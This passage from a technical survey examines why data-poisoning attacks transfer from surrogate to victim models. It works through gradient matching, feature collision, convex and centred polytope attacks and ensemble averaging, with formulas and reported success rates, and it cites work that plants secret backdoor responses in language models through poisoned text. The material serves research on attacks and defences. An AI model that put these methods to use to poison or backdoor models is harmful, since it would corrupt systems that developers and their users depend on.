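But the experiments don't test this explanation against the simpler one that forests and neural networks have little in common with linear surrogates, so the poisons were poorly suited to them. Measuring gradient alignment can't check this for forests, because they have no gradients. The forests weren't robust in general, either. Evasion attacks made on other models easily fooled them on the same digits, because a tree may change its prediction when a single pixel crosses a threshold.

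### Victims that choose their regularization after the attack

Matching the surrogate's regularization to the victim's assumes that the victim's is fixed. In practice, developers often tune it to the data, which now contains poison. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) points out that earlier attacks, including the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues, ignored this tuning.

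Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, model poisoning as a game in which the attacker chooses poisons to maximize the loss on a small, trusted validation set and the victim chooses the regularization strength to minimize the same loss. They tested logistic regression and small neural networks on three two-class image tasks with 5,000 training images, replacing up to 35% of them with poison. The trusted set had 500 or 1,000 images.

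Logistic regression was very vulnerable without regularization, and almost as vulnerable under the standard practice of choosing the penalty by cross-validation on clean data and then keeping it fixed. A very large fixed penalty limited the damage but made the model underfit when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. Choosing the penalty on the trusted set gave good performance without an attack and only a moderate rise in error under attack. The chosen penalty grew with the amount of poison and then levelled off. The benefit was greater for the neural networks, which fits the view that complex victim models are more vulnerable to poisoning.

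Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything, so they did not measure transfer. Still, their results complicate the advice to match the victim's regularization. A victim with trusted data will regularize more when its training data is poisoned, so an attacker who correctly guesses the penalty for clean data may end up with the wrong surrogate. The surrogate would have to match the penalty the victim chooses after poisoning. A victim without trusted data may not regularize more, since poison would also contaminate the images used to choose the penalty.

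### How far the matching rule extends

The choice of dataset can matter much more than regularization. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading availability attacks on linear classifiers with 3% poison, again with full knowledge of the victim. The strongest attack raised a linear SVM's error by 2.4 percentage points for distinguishing 1s from 7s, by 6.6 points for 4s from 9s, and by 31.9 points for spam from legitimate email. Attacks did less damage when the classes were far apart with little spread and the attacker had limited room to place poisons.

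Suya and colleagues report that their conclusions barely depend on the regularization strength. This means the size of an effect measured on 8s and 9s may not carry over to other tasks, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, which compares two victims on the same data. They also criticize earlier evaluations for using very small subsets of the digits, and the 500 training images behind the earlier result are a small subset.

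Evidence from neural networks gives less support for matching the surrogate to the victim. *Beyond Full Poisoning* compares three surrogates for an availability attack on CIFAR-10. Poisons made with a small three-layer network did the most damage, although all the victims were much deeper, and their advantage was clearest on the 121-layer DenseNet. *Winter Soldier* (2025) used poisoned text to teach language models secret responses, with surrogates and victims of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The poisons transferred between sizes, and those designed on larger models were more effective on smaller ones. Both papers varied network size or architecture rather than regularization, so neither tests the rule directly. But if matching mattered as much for neural networks as it seems to for SVMs, these mismatched surrogates should have done worse.

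## The view that poisons transfer by steering the victim's training gradients

The poisoning gradient of Demontis and colleagues describes where the victim's weights end up after training, while Geiping and colleagues study how the weights get there. Training moves the weights in many small steps, each against the gradient of the training loss, so an attacker who influences that gradient throughout training can influence the result. On this account, a poison transfers if it pushes an unfamiliar victim's weights towards the same mistake.

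### Imitating a mislabelled image

Suppose a clean-label attacker wants a model to classify a particular picture of an otter as a Labrador retriever. The attacker can't add the otter to the training data with a false label, but can use gradient matching, which alters real Labrador pictures until they produce nearly the same parameter gradient as the mislabelled otter would.

Write $a$ for the gradient the attacker wants to imitate and $p$ for the summed gradient of the poisons, which keep their correct labels:

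$$a(w)=\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(x_{\mathrm{target}}),y_{\mathrm{false}}\big),\qquad p(w,\delta)=\sum_i\nabla_w\,\ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big).$$

Ideally, the poisons' average gradient would equal $a$ at all the weights the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible, because gradients vary enormously in size over the course of training. They match only the direction, and only at the fixed weights $\hat w$ of a surrogate already trained on clean data, by minimizing

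$$B(\delta)=1-\frac{a(\hat w)^{\top}p(\hat w,\delta)}{\lVert a(\hat w)\rVert\,\lVert p(\hat w,\delta)\rVert}.$$

$B$ is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The calculation uses only the target and the poisons and does not simulate a training run. Poisoning ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, took less than four GPU-hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the earlier method of Huang and colleagues would have taken more than 500 GPU-days.

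### What the descent proposition proves

Their theoretical argument concerns a victim trained by gradient descent. At step $k$, let $g_k$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $a_k$ the gradient of the attacker's loss $A$ at the same weights, and $\gamma_k$ the angle between them. The victim takes a step of size $\alpha_k$ against $g_k$. If the gradient of $A$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights move, then

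$$A(w_{k+1})\le A(w_k)-\alpha_k\lVert a_k\rVert\lVert g_k\rVert\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2L\lVert g_k\rVert^2.$$

The second term on the right is the progress the step makes for the attacker, and the third allows for the curvature of the attacker's loss. The attacker's loss therefore falls whenever

$$\alpha_k<\frac{\lVert a_k\rVert\cos\gamma_k}{L\,\lVert g_k\rVert}.$$

(The published proposition inverts the ratio of lengths, but its proof gives this version.) If the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, a small enough training step on the victim also lowers the attacker's loss. If the cosine stays above some fixed positive number from some point on, and the steps don't shrink too fast, $a_k$ goes to zero. The victim then settles where small weight changes no longer lower the attacker's loss to first order. That loss could still be too high for the target to get the false label, so the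 proposition doesn't guarantee a successful attack.

The proposition also assumes more than the attack provides. It requires the gradients to be aligned throughout the victim's training, which starts from random weights, but the attacker aligns them only at one set of trained weights from another model. It also concerns the gradient of all the training data, typically 99% of which is clean, while the attacker aligns only the poisons' gradient with the target's.

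The clean data can affect whether a training step helps the attacker. Suppose the clean images' average gradient has a component of −0.02 along $a$, which pulls the target towards its true class. The poisons' average gradient has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with $a$, so its component is 3. With 1% poison, the total is 0.99 × (−0.02) + 0.01 × 3 = 0.0102, which is positive, so a small step helps the attacker. If the poisons' gradient were half as long, the total would be −0.0048 and the step would hurt the attacker. $B$ is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the gradient's length.

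### Two kinds of gradient alignment

Demontis and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare the input gradients of the surrogate and victim models. Gradient matching works within one model, comparing the parameter gradients of the poison images with those of the mislabelled target. The parameter gradients of a surrogate and a victim with different architectures can't be compared directly because they have different numbers of entries.

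Geiping and colleagues cite earlier work on evasion as a reason to expect gradient alignment to help in poisoning too. But a poison's gradient could match the target gradient perfectly on the surrogate and not at all on the victim, so the steering account holds only if alignment at the surrogate's weights carries over to the victim's.

Geiping and colleagues support this view with the limiting case of unlimited perturbations, where the best poison is a copy of the target, which produces the right gradient at any weights. Small perturbations don't guarantee this. In logistic regression, an image's parameter gradient is a multiple of the image, so the cosine between the gradients of a poison and a target with the same label equals the cosine between the two images. That cosine doesn't depend on the weights, but a barely visible change to the poison can hardly affect it. In a deep network, such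 a change can align the gradients on the surrogate, but the alignment may not hold at different weights.

The two accounts are mathematically related. Leaving aside the normalization, the change to a poison that most increases its match with $a$ is $(\nabla_x\nabla_w\ell)\,a$, which is the formula from implicit differentiation without the inverse Hessian. Gradient matching thus optimizes the poison's immediate effect on the weights and ignores how the rest of the training data counteracts it. Koh and Liang's experiment with handwritten digits showed that leaving out the Hessian can misrepresent a training point's final effect.

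### Alignment and success on newly trained victims

Geiping and colleagues tested whether alignment persists through a full training run. They trained one ResNet-18 on clean data and another on poisoned data, and measured the cosine between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each training batch, averaged over each epoch. The average cosine was positive for both networks early in training. It stayed positive throughout on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, meaning that ordinary training was raising the loss on the false label.

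The batches included clean images, so this measurement addresses both gaps in the argument. When 1% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 128 images contains only about one poison on average, and Geiping and colleagues stress that the sign of the alignment matters more than its size. However, the victim had the same architecture as the surrogate, and an average over an epoch can hide many steps in the wrong direction.

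Poisons can transfer very reliably to victims trained from new random weights. With a perturbation cap of 16/255 and no augmentation, poisons designed on one ResNet-18 succeeded on every newly trained ResNet-18, across ten targets with eight victims each. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim used augmentation that the attacker hadn't allowed for. A single set of surrogate weights can therefore be enough when the victim has the same architecture and trains without augmentation.

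On Schwarzschild and colleagues' harder benchmark, poisons designed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 36% on MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11. The average, about 30%, is slightly higher than the 26% that Schwarzschild and colleagues reported for the same method.

On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues used downloaded pretrained networks as surrogates. Altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 fooled newly trained ResNet-18s 80% of the time, over ten targets with one victim each. That 0.05% is about 640 images, all from the attacker's chosen class. No ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training images, so the attacker altered roughly half of the class or more.

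The surrogate and victim didn't need to train on identical data. In a test with five runs, the surrogate trained on a random half of ImageNet and the victim on another random half, which included only some of the poisons. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, and 60% of the time when each model used only 30% of the data.

The test on Google's Cloud AutoML is weaker evidence. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the images for one target, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and a much looser cap of 32/255, and had the service train five models. The false label was among the top five predictions for all five models, but it came first, the usual measure of success, for only one.

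### Why the poisons did badly on VGG11

Gradient matching can poison VGG11. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks meant to make models misclassify a particular car from any angle, giving the attacker ten photographs of the car and a perturbation cap of 16/255. When VGG11 was both surrogate and victim, matching only the gradient's direction succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 82% for ResNet-18. The 8% on the benchmark therefore probably has more to do with the change of architecture than with VGG11 itself. Using four ResNet-18 surrogates didn't help, with 7% success on VGG11, but a mixture of architectures that included VGG11 raised this to 35%.

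Chen and colleagues argue that part of the problem is the length of the gradient. A correctly labelled image usually has a small gradient once a network has learned its class, while the mislabelled target has a large one. Poisons that match only the direction of the target's gradient may be too weak to outweigh the clean data, as in the example above. Chen and colleagues tried minimizing the Euclidean distance between the poison and target gradients, which depends on both length and direction, and also multiplying that distance by $B$. The table gives success rates on the benchmark in percent, all with one ResNet-18 surrogate.

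| What the attacker minimizes | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in direction, as in Geiping and colleagues | 45 | 36 | 8 |
| Euclidean distance | 19 | 7 | 30 |
| Product of the two, as in Chen and colleagues | 52 | 42 | 20 |

The product more than doubled success on VGG11, which is unlikely to be chance with 100 trials. So some of the original drop came from the choice of objective, and 8% understates how well poisons from a ResNet-18 can transfer. But Euclidean distance alone made the poisons much worse on the surrogate's own architecture and better on VGG11, whereas correcting their strength should have helped on both if they had simply been too weak. Euclidean distance may produce poisons that depend on different features of the images, though Chen and colleagues don't test this.

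Transfer between ResNet-18 and VGG11 is also lopsided. In the car experiments using the product, poisons from ResNet-18 succeeded on VGG11 17% of the time, while poisons from VGG11 succeeded on ResNet-18 80% of the time. When the surrogate and victim shared an architecture, the success rate was 84% for VGG11 and 90% for ResNet-18. VGG11 was the best surrogate overall, and its poisons succeeded 61% of the time even on LeViT-384, a network with attention layers.

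This is also awkward for the input-gradient account. The cosine between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so in its simplest form the account predicts that each surrogate should keep a similar fraction of the white-box damage. The fractions here are about 0.2 and 0.9. This doesn't refute the theory, because success rates aren't losses and the two attacks end at different poisons, where the alignment may differ. But it suggests that some surrogates lead to more general poisons than others. Chen and colleagues note that VGG11 lacks ResNet-18's residual connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, but they don't test whether this explains the difference.

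The steering account therefore explains how a poison works better than why it transfers. If the poisons' gradient matches the target's on the victim, training will tend to teach the false label, but the account doesn't predict which victims will preserve the match. Neither paper reports the alignment in a VGG11 victim while it trains on poisons from a ResNet-18, which would be a direct test. If the alignment disappeared, that would explain the failures. If it stayed positive and the attack still failed, steering would be only part of the explanation.

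### Gradient matching in language models

More recently, *Winter Soldier* extended gradient matching to text. Its poisoned text taught victims secret responses that appeared nowhere in the training data. The victims started training from different random weights than the surrogates. For a victim with 135 million parameters, the evidence that it had learned the secrets was strongest with the largest surrogate, which had 1.4 billion parameters (p = 3 × 10⁻¹¹), and weakest with one the victim's own size (p = 8 × 10⁻⁴). In the car experiments, by contrast, each architecture was easiest to poison with a surrogate of its own kind.

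A simpler method, which paired individual words of the secret prompt and response in random text, worked much less well, so the poisons seem to do more than create word associations. But all the models had similar designs and the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, so *Winter Soldier* doesn't establish that the poisons would work on a model with a different tokenizer. The poisoned text was also gibberish that a quality filter caught easily, so the attack had far more freedom than one that makes invisible changes to photographs. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) also applies gradient matching to text, using a surrogate with the victim's architecture.

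Even when the surrogate and victim share an architecture, success depends heavily on the target. Xu and colleagues found that the success of gradient matching varied widely among airplane pictures. Some targets may need a gradient that slightly altered images can't easily produce.

### Which gradients data can produce

In some forms of distributed learning, participants compute gradients on their own machines and send them to a central server, so a malicious participant can send any numbers in place of a real gradient. A data poisoner has less control because each gradient must come from some image and label, and a clean-label poisoner can use only images close to real ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, so 500 poisons have about 1.5 million in total, far fewer than the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18.

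Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, measured how much this restriction weakens an attack. They took known gradient attacks and searched for images whose gradients had the same effect. To make the comparison fair, they let both the gradient attacker and the data poisoner see the victim's current weights and intervene at every training step. Both attackers tried to ruin a small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

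Sending malicious gradients directly reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, with only 1% contamination. When the attacker used poisoned images instead and the victim used plain gradient descent, one attack made training collapse in three out of four runs at 1% contamination. The images never caused a collapse against Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient before using it. Accuracy fell only from 67% to 66% at 1% contamination and to about 62% at 20%, although training took much longer to reach its best result. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the victim's resilience to Adam's rescaling, but direct gradient attacks still reduced the same victim to guessing, so the limited range of gradients that images can produce must also have mattered.

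The attack also weakened as limits on the images tightened. It did the most damage when pixel values could be anything, less when the poisons had to be valid images, and least when they had to stay close to real ones. Bouaziz and colleagues leave surrogates to future work, so their results are closer to an upper bound on what an attacker could do without access to the victim's weights. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) studies an even more restricted attacker, who can change only labels and chooses them at each step to turn the training gradient away from the direction it would have without the attack.

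For logistic regression, the limit has an exact form. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask how much poison it takes to make training end at weights $w$ chosen by the attacker. The gradients of the clean and poisoned data must cancel there. If $x$ is a training point multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, its parameter gradient has the following product with $w$:

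$$w^{\top}\nabla_w\ell=\frac{-t}{1+e^{t}},\qquad t=w^{\top}x.$$

The product of a poison's gradient with $w$ is never below about −0.28, however extreme the point. A poison can easily push the weights back towards zero, but it can push them outwards only weakly, because a point that the model already classifies confidently has almost no gradient. If the clean data's average gradient has a product of 0.014 with $w$, the attacker needs at least 0.014/0.28, or 5%, as many poisons as clean points. With fewer, no poisons can make training end at $w$. Least-squares regression has no such threshold if the poisons can be arbitrarily large.

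Lu and colleagues also criticize gradient matching for aligning gradients' directions without controlling their lengths. Their own availability attack tries to cancel the whole gradient at the chosen weights. With poisons numbering 3% of the clean images, it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for an adapted version of gradient matching. Their threshold applies less directly to targeted attacks, because any weights that misclassify the target will do, and some of them may be reachable with very little poison.

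## The view that transfer depends on a shared feature extractor

An attacker who controls only the data has an easier job if the victim uses a frozen feature extractor, because most of the victim's weights then never change. If the attacker has the same extractor, they know exactly which features the victim's classifier will use. On this view, a poison transfers to the extent that the victim's features resemble the surrogate's.

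### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind. Write $h(x)$ for an image's features, meaning the outputs of the last layer before the final classifier. To get a particular fish $x_t$ classified as a dog, the attacker starts with an ordinary photograph $b$ of a dog and looks for the image

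$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \lVert h(x)-h(x_t)\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the image's features towards the fish's, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's. A human checker sees a dog and labels it "dog", but the network computes features close to the fish's. Training on this image pushes the linear classifier to put those features on the dog side of its boundary. The real fish has almost the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

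Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They added one poison to 1,800 clean photographs of dogs and fish and retrained the final layer, repeating the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target. Every attack succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class, while test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Koh and Liang's earlier attack had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, and most of the rotation happened in the first epoch.

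The conditions favoured the attacker because InceptionV3 computes 2,048 features, more than the number of training images, so a linear classifier can fit any labels unless two images are identical. The classifier was therefore certain to learn the poison's label. Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible. On the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, feature collision succeeded only 22% of the time even when the victim used the attacker's extractor. That benchmark has more training images than features, and its images are much smaller, which leaves the attacker fewer pixels to adjust.

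### When the victim trains every layer

A feature collision may not last when the victim fine-tunes the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues used one poisoned frog image to try to make a small pretrained CIFAR-10 network classify an airplane as a frog. Before fine-tuning, the poison and the airplane overlapped in feature space, as intended. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the decision boundary had barely moved.

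They argue that the poison exploits flaws in how the early layers extract features. Because the poison is labeled "frog", training corrects those flaws, and the early layers learn to tell the poison from the airplane again. The final classifier then does not need to change.

To prevent this separation, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each poison, at up to 30% opacity, and used 50 poisons made from different images. With a bird as the target, the attack got the network to classify it as a dog about 60% of the time. The boundary still moved by only fractions of a degree, but the early layers changed so that the target's features moved into the wrong class along with the poisons'. The attack also worked better on unusual targets, with a 70% success rate on the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified least confidently, compared with 53% on random ones.

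### Surrounding the target

Even with a frozen extractor, feature collision transfers poorly if the victim's extractor differs from the surrogate's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that two images with nearly the same features in one network may have very different features in another. The attacker must also match hundreds or thousands of the target's features at once, and when there are several surrogates, must do so in every surrogate. The resulting poisons often show a visible outline of the target.

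Zhu and colleagues loosen the requirement. Their convex polytope attack places several poisons around the target in feature space, and no single poison has to be close to it. The justification is a proposition about linear classifiers, which states that two conditions are equivalent:

1. Every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to class $\ell$ also assigns the target to $\ell$.
2. The target's features are a convex combination of the poisons' features, meaning $h_t=\sum_j c_jh_j$ with weights $c_j\ge 0$ that add up to 1.

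It is easy to prove that the second condition implies the first. A linear classifier gives each class $i$ the score $w_i^{\top}h+b_i$ and picks the highest. The lead of class $\ell$ over a rival $i$ is

$$m_i(h)=(w_\ell-w_i)^{\top}h+(b_\ell-b_i).$$

Because the weights add up to 1, substituting $h_t=\sum_jc_jh_j$ gives

$$m_i(h_t)=\sum_jc_j\,m_i(h_j).$$

If the classifier assigns every poison to $\ell$, every lead on the right is positive. The target's lead is a weighted average of them, so it is positive too. The converse holds because a flat boundary can always separate a target outside the polytope from the poisons, and a classifier with that boundary would classify both correctly.

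On an unfamiliar extractor, the target will almost never lie exactly inside the polytope. Five poisons span at most four dimensions of a space that may have hundreds, so nearly any disturbance pushes the target out. What helps the attacker is that being close is often enough. If the target misses the polytope by a vector $r$, the same calculation gives

$$m_i(h_t)=\sum_jc_j\,m_i(h_j)+(w_\ell-w_i)^{\top}r.$$

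Suppose the poisons' average lead is 2 and $w_\ell-w_i$ has length 4. The false label then outscores that rival on the target as long as $r$ is shorter than 0.5. Feature collision requires the target to be similarly close to one particular poison, but here it can be close to any point of the polytope, which leaves more room for differences between extractors.

Zhu and colleagues tested the polytope attack on CIFAR-10 by trying to get 50 pictures of frogs classified as ships. They altered five of the victim's 500 fine-tuning images by up to about 25/255, using 18 surrogates with six architectures. Some victims had one of two architectures that none of the surrogates used. With frozen extractors, feature collision succeeded at most half the time on every victim, while the polytope attack succeeded about half the time or more on most of them.

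When the victims fine-tuned every layer, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. The attack failed completely on ResNet-50, even though that architecture was among the surrogates, and worked best on the smaller ResNet-18, which was not. Zhu and colleagues suggest that networks that generalize better can learn to distinguish the poisons' class from the target's. Among linear classifiers, by contrast, the more complex victims were easier to damage.

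They then required the poisons to surround the target in the features of several layers at once, so that the early layers could not easily separate the poisons from the target. The success rate rose above 60% for every architecture among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, whose design differs more from the surrogates' designs, remained very hard to poison.

### Putting the target in the centre

Once the target is inside the polytope, Zhu and colleagues' objective gives the attacker no reason to move it further from the edge. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fix all the weights at $1/k$ for $k$ poisons and minimize

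$$\Big\lVert h_t-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_j\Big\rVert^2,$$

scaled by the size of the target's features and added up over the surrogates. The poisons' average now has to match the target. In the same frog-and-ship experiment, this raised the average success rate by 7.44 percentage points for frozen extractors and 26.75 points for full fine-tuning. Those figures also include a benefit from averaging over random variations of each surrogate. Without that averaging, the gain for full fine-tuning was 18.25 points. None of the versions transferred to a fully fine-tuned GoogLeNet.

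To check whether centring was responsible, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. More equal weights generally gave higher success rates, especially on architectures not used among the surrogates. The original polytope attack tends to produce weights about as uneven as 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

A simpler reason than distance from the edge may be that equal weights average out errors better. Suppose each poison's features shift by an independent random error when the extractor changes. The variance of the error in their weighted average is then $\sum_jc_j^2$ times that of a single poison's error. This factor is 0.2 for five equal weights and about 0.42 for the uneven ones, so equal weights roughly halve the variance. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but equal weights also keep the attack from depending on one or two poisons.

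The proposition also requires the victim to assign every poison to its labelled class, and this often fails too. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments with five poisons, victims assigned only 84% of the poisons to their labelled class. When attacks failed, it was usually because clean images from the target's true class lay close to the target in the victim's feature space and outweighed the poisons. The victim even assigned some of the poisons to that class. Using ten poisons instead of five raised the success rate from 42.5% to 57.75%, although the additional poisons did not generally surround the target any better.

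### How similar the extractors must be

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark gives the attacker one ResNet-18 extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the poisons made for it also on a ResNet-18 with different weights and on two deeper ResNets. The table gives success rates in percent, with all extractors frozen.

| Victim's extractor | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Centred polytope |
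|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's own ResNet-18 | 22 | 33 | 85 |
| ResNet-18 with different weights | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| VGG11 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Changing only the weights removed nearly all of the centred attack's success, and changing the architecture as well made little further difference. Some of the remaining successes may be targets that the victim would have misclassified anyway. For poisons made on a single surrogate, knowing the victim's architecture helps an attacker little without its weights. A victim who downloads a popular extractor is much more vulnerable than one who privately trains the same architecture.

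These rates are far below the roughly 50% in the frog-and-ship experiments. The benchmark's tighter perturbation cap of 8/255 explains only part of the gap, since Aghakhani and colleagues' attack still succeeded 33% of the time under nearly the same cap. It probably matters more that they used many surrogates and fine-tuned their victims on images from the pretraining dataset.

The extractor's training data also matters. In most of these experiments, surrogates and victims were pretrained on the same images. When Aghakhani and colleagues gave the two separate halves of the data, attack success with frozen extractors fell to 20–25%, and centring the target hardly helped. This suggests that extractors resemble one another partly because they learned from the same images, and that an attacker with several surrogates can exploit the resemblance even across architectures.

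### The link to gradient matching

Feature-based attacks and gradient matching, which imitates the parameter gradient of the mislabelled target, are closely related. In a final linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the gradient for one example is $e\,h^{\top}$. Here $h$ is the example's feature vector and $e$ is its error, the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others). Leaving aside the constant terms $b_i$, the product of the gradients for a poison and the mislabelled target is

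$$\big\langle e_ph_p^{\top},\,e_th_t^{\top}\big\rangle=(e_p^{\top}e_t)\,(h_p^{\top}h_t).$$

The match between the gradients is thus the similarity of the errors times the similarity of the features. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) uses this decomposition to find mislabelled training data. Nguyen and colleagues note that when two examples have the same label, the sign of the product depends only on the features. This applies to a clean-label attack, because the poison's correct label is also the false label the attacker wants the model to give the target.

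For example, suppose the target fish has features (2, 4) and the model gives it a 90% probability of being a fish. With the false label "dog", its error is (0.9, −0.9). A poison that collides with the target has the same features and error, so the dot product of their errors times the dot product of their features is 1.62 × 20 = 32.4. An ordinary dog with features (4, −1), which the model classifies with 99% confidence, has an error of (0.01, −0.01), so the same calculation gives 0.018 × 4 = 0.072. The poison's gradient therefore has 450 times as much effect on the target's loss as the ordinary dog's.

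With a frozen extractor, an exact collision makes the two gradients identical at every step of training, because the features never change and any linear classifier makes the same prediction for the poison and the target. Geiping and colleagues considered identical gradients throughout training infeasible for a whole network, where they could match only the gradients' direction at one set of weights. The exact match helps explain why a single poison can be so reliable when the victim shares the attacker's extractor.

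If all the layers train, the product of the two full gradients is a sum with one term for each layer, and a feature collision controls only the last layer's term. The gradient for an earlier layer also depends on that layer's inputs, and in the layers closest to the pixels the poison still resembles an ordinary dog. The early layers can therefore learn to separate the poison from the fish. Surrounding the target with poisons in several layers at once partly addresses this problem.

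Last-layer gradients can also make examples look more alike than gradients from the rest of the network do. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, compared the parameter gradients of pairs of news articles in a small text classifier and found an average cosine of 0.23 in the last layer but 0.035 in the first. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) still uses the last-layer product to approximate the full one when training language models by reinforcement learning, on the hypothesis that the models' internal features stay fairly stable. That assumption is reasonable for a pretrained network that changes little, but it fails for one that starts from random weights.

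### Victims trained from scratch

Geiping and colleagues compared the objectives on victims trained from scratch by replacing gradient matching in their attack with feature collision or the centred polytope. They kept the rest of the attack the same, including a single surrogate with the victim's architecture. The figures are success rates in percent over ten targets, with eight victims per target.

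| Victim and perturbation cap | Feature collision | Centred polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 16/255 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 90 |
| Six-layer convolutional network, 32/255 | 52.5 | 78.75 | 86.25 |

On ResNet-18, feature collision succeeded against one victim out of 80, and the centred polytope succeeded against three. On the shallower network, the difference between the centred polytope and gradient matching was within the margin of error. This fits the idea that a deeper network has more opportunity to separate the poisons from the target, although the shallow network's looser cap may explain some of the difference between the two networks.

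Geiping and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 poisoned by gradient matching and found that the poisons' features were distributed like those of clean images and did not collide with the target's. A successful poison therefore doesn't have to resemble the target in the victim's final features, so a shared feature extractor can't be the general explanation of transfer.

Feature-based attacks do poorly on victims trained from scratch, with one notable exception. On Schwarzschild and colleagues' TinyImageNet test, the centred polytope attack succeeded most often, at 44%, compared with 32% for gradient matching, 4% for feature collision and 0% for the original polytope attack. The test had only 25 trials, so the attack's lead over gradient matching is only three successes and could easily be chance. But 11 successes out of 25 are too many to dismiss, given that the same attack succeeded about 2%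 of the time on CIFAR-10.

Aghakhani and colleagues don't explain the result. TinyImageNet's larger images may have helped by giving the attacker more pixels to adjust. The proportion of poisoned images may also have mattered. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the 250 poisons made up half of the attacker's chosen class, compared with a tenth on CIFAR-10. With so much of the class poisoned, the victim may be less able to learn features that separate the poisons from the target. The surrogate and victim were both VGG16 networks, so the result doesn't show that these poisons would transfer to a different architecture.

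## The view that transfer comes from averaging over many possible victims

An attacker rarely knows exactly which network the victim will end up with, but may know what kind to expect. On the averaging view, the attacker therefore faces a generalization problem, like a developer whose model must work on future data. A poison fitted to a single surrogate may generalize badly, as a model fitted to a single example usually does. A poison that works on many varied networks is more likely to work on the victim's.

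Let $v$ stand for everything the attacker doesn't know about the victim, such as its architecture, starting weights, data order and augmentation. Write $A_v(\delta)$ for the attacker's loss on that victim after it trains on the poison $\delta$. The attacker wants a low average loss over all likely victims, but can compute only an average over $m$ surrogates $s_1,\dots,s_m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[A_v(\delta)\big]\approx\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}A_{s_i}(\delta).$$

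Suppose poison P gives losses of 0.1, 2.0 and 2.4 on three surrogates, while poison Q gives 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. An attacker who has only the first surrogate will choose P, but one who averages over all three will choose Q, because its average loss is 0.9 and P's is 1.5.

### Ensembles and dropout

The most direct method is to design the poison on an ensemble of separately trained surrogates. Zhu and colleagues would ideally have used arbitrarily many networks of the victim's kind, but memory limited them to 12 or 18. They used three networks of each architecture to average over both architecture and random initialization.

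They added variety with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons. At each step in designing the poison, each neuron drops out with probability $p$, and the outputs of the remaining neurons are multiplied by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected signal the same. With $p=0.25$, the remaining outputs grow by a third. A layer of 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ possible on-off patterns, so the attacker gets a new subnetwork at each step without storing another network. These subnetworks share weights, so they are probably less varied than networks trained separately.

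For one target, Zhu and colleagues show that dropout lowered the attacker's loss on the victims for feature collision and lowered it much more for the polytope attack, although the victims trained without dropout. Similar averaging also improved Aghakhani and colleagues' centred polytope attack.

### MetaPoison's surrogates of different ages

Huang and colleagues also average over the stages of training. Their attack, MetaPoison, simulates a little of the victim's training instead of matching features or gradients. Starting from a surrogate's current weights $w_0$, it takes two training steps on data that includes the poison:

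$$w_1=w_0-\alpha\nabla_wJ(w_0,\delta),\qquad w_2=w_1-\alpha\nabla_wJ(w_1,\delta).$$

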